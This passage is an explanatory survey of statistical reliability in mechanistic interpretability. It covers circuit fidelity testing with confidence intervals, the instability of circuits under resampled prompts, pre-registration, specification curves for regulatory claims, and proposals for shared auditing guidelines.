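Swaps with rare names get a weight of 0.1/0.55, or 0.18, and the others get 0.9/0.45, or 2. The weighted failure rate is 0.55 × 0.5 × 0.18, which is 5% again. Drawing half of the swaps from Π keeps every weight at or below 2, so a few tests can't dominate the result.

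The weighting works, but in Asiaee's trials the search needed more tests than ordinary sampling. To show that one account's fidelity was below 70%, a search guided by past failures took a median of 118 tests, compared with 88 for ordinary sampling. To show that another account's fidelity was above 90%, the search took 3,800 tests and ordinary sampling took 1,217. There were only five runs of each, but the search seems more useful for the failures it finds than for its speed.

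### Results for image models and GPT-2

Asiaee tried CIF on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The accounts were compressed copies that kept some of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped every kept unit, with probability p, for its value on another image, and checked whether the copy and the original gave the same answer. These are the fidelity scores for copies with 256 units:

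| How the copy was made | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keep random units | 0.954 | 0.521 |

At p = 0.1, a test swaps about 26 units. The betting method needed 64 tests to establish that the best copy's fidelity was at least 90%, while the simple method needed 1,141. At p = 0.5, a test swaps about 128 units, and no compressed copy reached 90%. The same copy can therefore be rated highly faithful or well short of that, depending on Π. Neither value of p is the correct one. Swapping half the units at random blends two images, so the lower scores may partly reflect how the networks handle off-distribution states.

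The intervention distribution also affected how much the score depended on the metric. For p up to 0.2, three measures of disagreement gave fidelity scores between 0.94 and 0.99, with overlapping intervals. At p = 0.5, counting matching answers gave 0.674 and a measure based on KL divergence gave 0.578, and their intervals did not overlap.

In GPT-2 small, Asiaee restored the clean activations of circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads on corrupted versions of the indirect object task. The recovered share was between 0.959 and 0.972 for every circuit. After 2,000 tests, the half-width of the confidence interval was about 0.07 with the simple method and 0.005 with the betting method. It took 102 tests to establish a recovery of at least 90% for the 13-head circuit and 110 for the 3-head circuit.

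These measurements are precise, but the score is lenient, because restoring clean activations is an easier test than ablating every connection outside the circuit. Asiaee also capped each recovered share at 100%, which removes any overshoot from the result. A circuit that recovers 150% on half of the prompts and 90% on the rest therefore scores 95%.

### When more tests don't help

A score can have a narrow confidence interval and still not measure causal faithfulness. If Π never changes one input alone, account B will pass all 4,612 tests even though it names the wrong one of two inputs. The analyst can then report with 95% confidence that its fidelity is at least 98%. Asiaee acknowledges that CIF reliably estimates a stated quantity but doesn't establish that the quantity captures the causal structure of interest.

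More prompts cannot make up for a poor choice of ablation. In one InterpBench model, Geng and colleagues found that the built-in circuit scored above the altered circuits under all three ablations. But when the altered circuits were compared with each other, resampling misranked 4.5% of pairs, mean ablation 9.9% and zero ablation 18.2%. More prompts would correct some of the near-ties, but where an ablation favours the worse circuit, they would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

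### How much the account itself varies

An interval around a score also treats the account as fixed, although a different sample of prompts might have produced a different circuit. Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on the indirect object, later-year and subject-verb agreement tasks. They changed the prompts in three ways and repeated the discovery each time:

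| Change to the prompts | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the original set with replacement, 100 times | 0.56 | 44% |
| Generate new sets | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrase | 0.80 | 15% |

Oddly, resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than generating new ones did. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, which may explain part of the difference. But for Llama on the indirect object task, circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts in the resampling runs and 15% in the runs with new prompts. That gap looks too large to come from resampling alone, so the runs may have differed in some other way. The paraphrasing row also leaves out subject-verb agreement, the task where Llama's circuits disagreed with the model most.

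The averages combine tasks with very different results. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, all the resampled circuits were identical. On the later-year task, the average overlap was 0.42 for one Llama model and 0.33 for the other. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8, a threshold that only one of their eight combinations of model and task would meet.

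Unstable circuits can still share some connections. Across 330 circuits found in GPT-2 small by varying many settings at once, only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared at all, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. An analyst could reasonably be confident about those seven and much less so about the rest.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats circuit discovery with random examples deleted and makes no decision about components whose place in the circuit is too uncertain. Its remaining decisions are guaranteed to stay the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset. The guarantee covers only specified kinds of edits, and it doesn't show that the circuit is correct.

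### Committing to a plan in advance

Statistical intervals can't correct for unreported analyses. When Simmons and colleagues combined four common kinds of analytic flexibility, such as choosing which outcome to report and whether to drop a condition, the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 61%. They used the same kind of flexibility on real data to reach the impossible conclusion that listening to a Beatles song made students almost a year and a half younger.

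Psychologists responded with *pre-registration*, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports that pre-registered studies tend to find smaller effects and more null results. This pattern is consistent with less selective reporting, but researchers who pre-register may also study different questions.

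Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents need pre-registration even more, because they involve many defensible choices and are very easy to rerun. The same is true of interpretability experiments. In Vaccaro's simulation of whether an irrelevant number sways language models, 2,430 specifications gave results ranging from a strong effect in one direction to a strong effect in the other.

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) combined pre-registration with a held-out test. They studied why language models write a wrong plus or minus sign in otherwise correct calculations. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, a direction for the sign and the pass marks for their predictions, then froze these choices and scored 2,253 new cases. Of 29 checks, 23 passed, and they reported the six that failed.

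Subtracting the direction flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in Llama-3.3-70B on one task, but almost none in Phi-4, even though the layers were just as easy to locate in that model. Researchers free to choose a model after seeing the results could have reported only Llama. With only 14 cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for Llama's success rate runs from 66% to nearly 100%.

Pre-registration also makes a surprising result easier to believe. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) fixed its analysis of a geometric property of sparse autoencoder features in advance, ran it once, and found the opposite of what it had predicted.

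However, a registered plan is harder to enforce in a study of a neural network than in a study of people. The model already exists, so an analyst can run the experiment privately, register the version that worked and run it again. Vaccaro's template therefore asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests, but this relies on their honesty. Pre-registration also doesn't guarantee that the chosen analysis is representative of the reasonable alternatives, as Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) point out in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*.

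### Reporting every defensible specification

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, propose running all the reasonable analyses instead of choosing one. The researcher lists the analyses that are justified, valid and not redundant, and plots all their results together. The plot shows whether a conclusion holds across most of the analyses or depends on a few.

Mahale turned this idea into a rule for technical documents that companies file with regulators. The filer declares the defensible specifications, with a citation for each option, and publishes the program that turns a circuit into a claim. The company may file a claim only if

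share of specifications that give the most common claim ≥ 1 − α

where α is the tolerated share of disagreement. Mahale set α at 5%, 10% or 20% before running the study. The most common claim about GPT-2 small had a share of 41.1%, far below even the 80% needed under the loosest rule. Making the claims vaguer didn't help enough. With only two possible claims, the more common one still reached just 73%.

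Someone has to decide which specifications are defensible, even though the rule doesn't require a regulator to decide which one is correct. Del Giudice and Gangestad show that if an analyst makes five two-way choices and wrongly treats both options as equally good each time, only one of the 32 resulting specifications, or 3%, is fully justified. The other 31 can then obscure a sound result.

A filer can also raise the share by narrowing the list of specifications. Mahale's circuits all gave the same claim at 5,000 connections, so a company that argued for that minimum could report 100% agreement and file, although random circuits would pass too. The share also depends on whether specifications that found no qualifying circuit are counted. Mahale's 41.1% excludes them, and including them lowers it to 19.6%. Mahale does require filers to report how many specifications they discarded.

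Del Giudice and Gangestad advise against pooling specifications that measure different effects. For circuits, this would mean computing the share separately for zero ablation and resampling wherever the two measure different effects. The rule would then be fairer, because it would test whether analysts who ask the same question get the same answer.

### Shared rules for auditing

More than one company or research team should decide which specifications are defensible. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) cites two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of how small networks learn the same mathematical operations. A third paper later found that both accounts were partly right, but that the methods used had made them impossible to compare.

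Lan and colleagues propose three remedies:

- A public platform would collect replications, criticisms and negative results that don't fit in a paper.
- Researchers would use this evidence to write and revise guidelines, such as testing methods on random models and reporting unfavourable cases.
- Auditing tools would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and warn readers if one of them fails.

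The guidelines are still general. An analyst who follows the advice to use several kinds of prompts, for example, must still decide which prompts and which ablation suit a given claim. The record of dependencies could be more useful. If researchers came to distrust zero ablation for some tasks, the record would show which published circuits rely on it. The platform has no established users yet, and Lan and colleagues say nobody should rely on such a system until it has been tested in practice. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, so they want auditors to treat the guidelines as only one part of judging a study.
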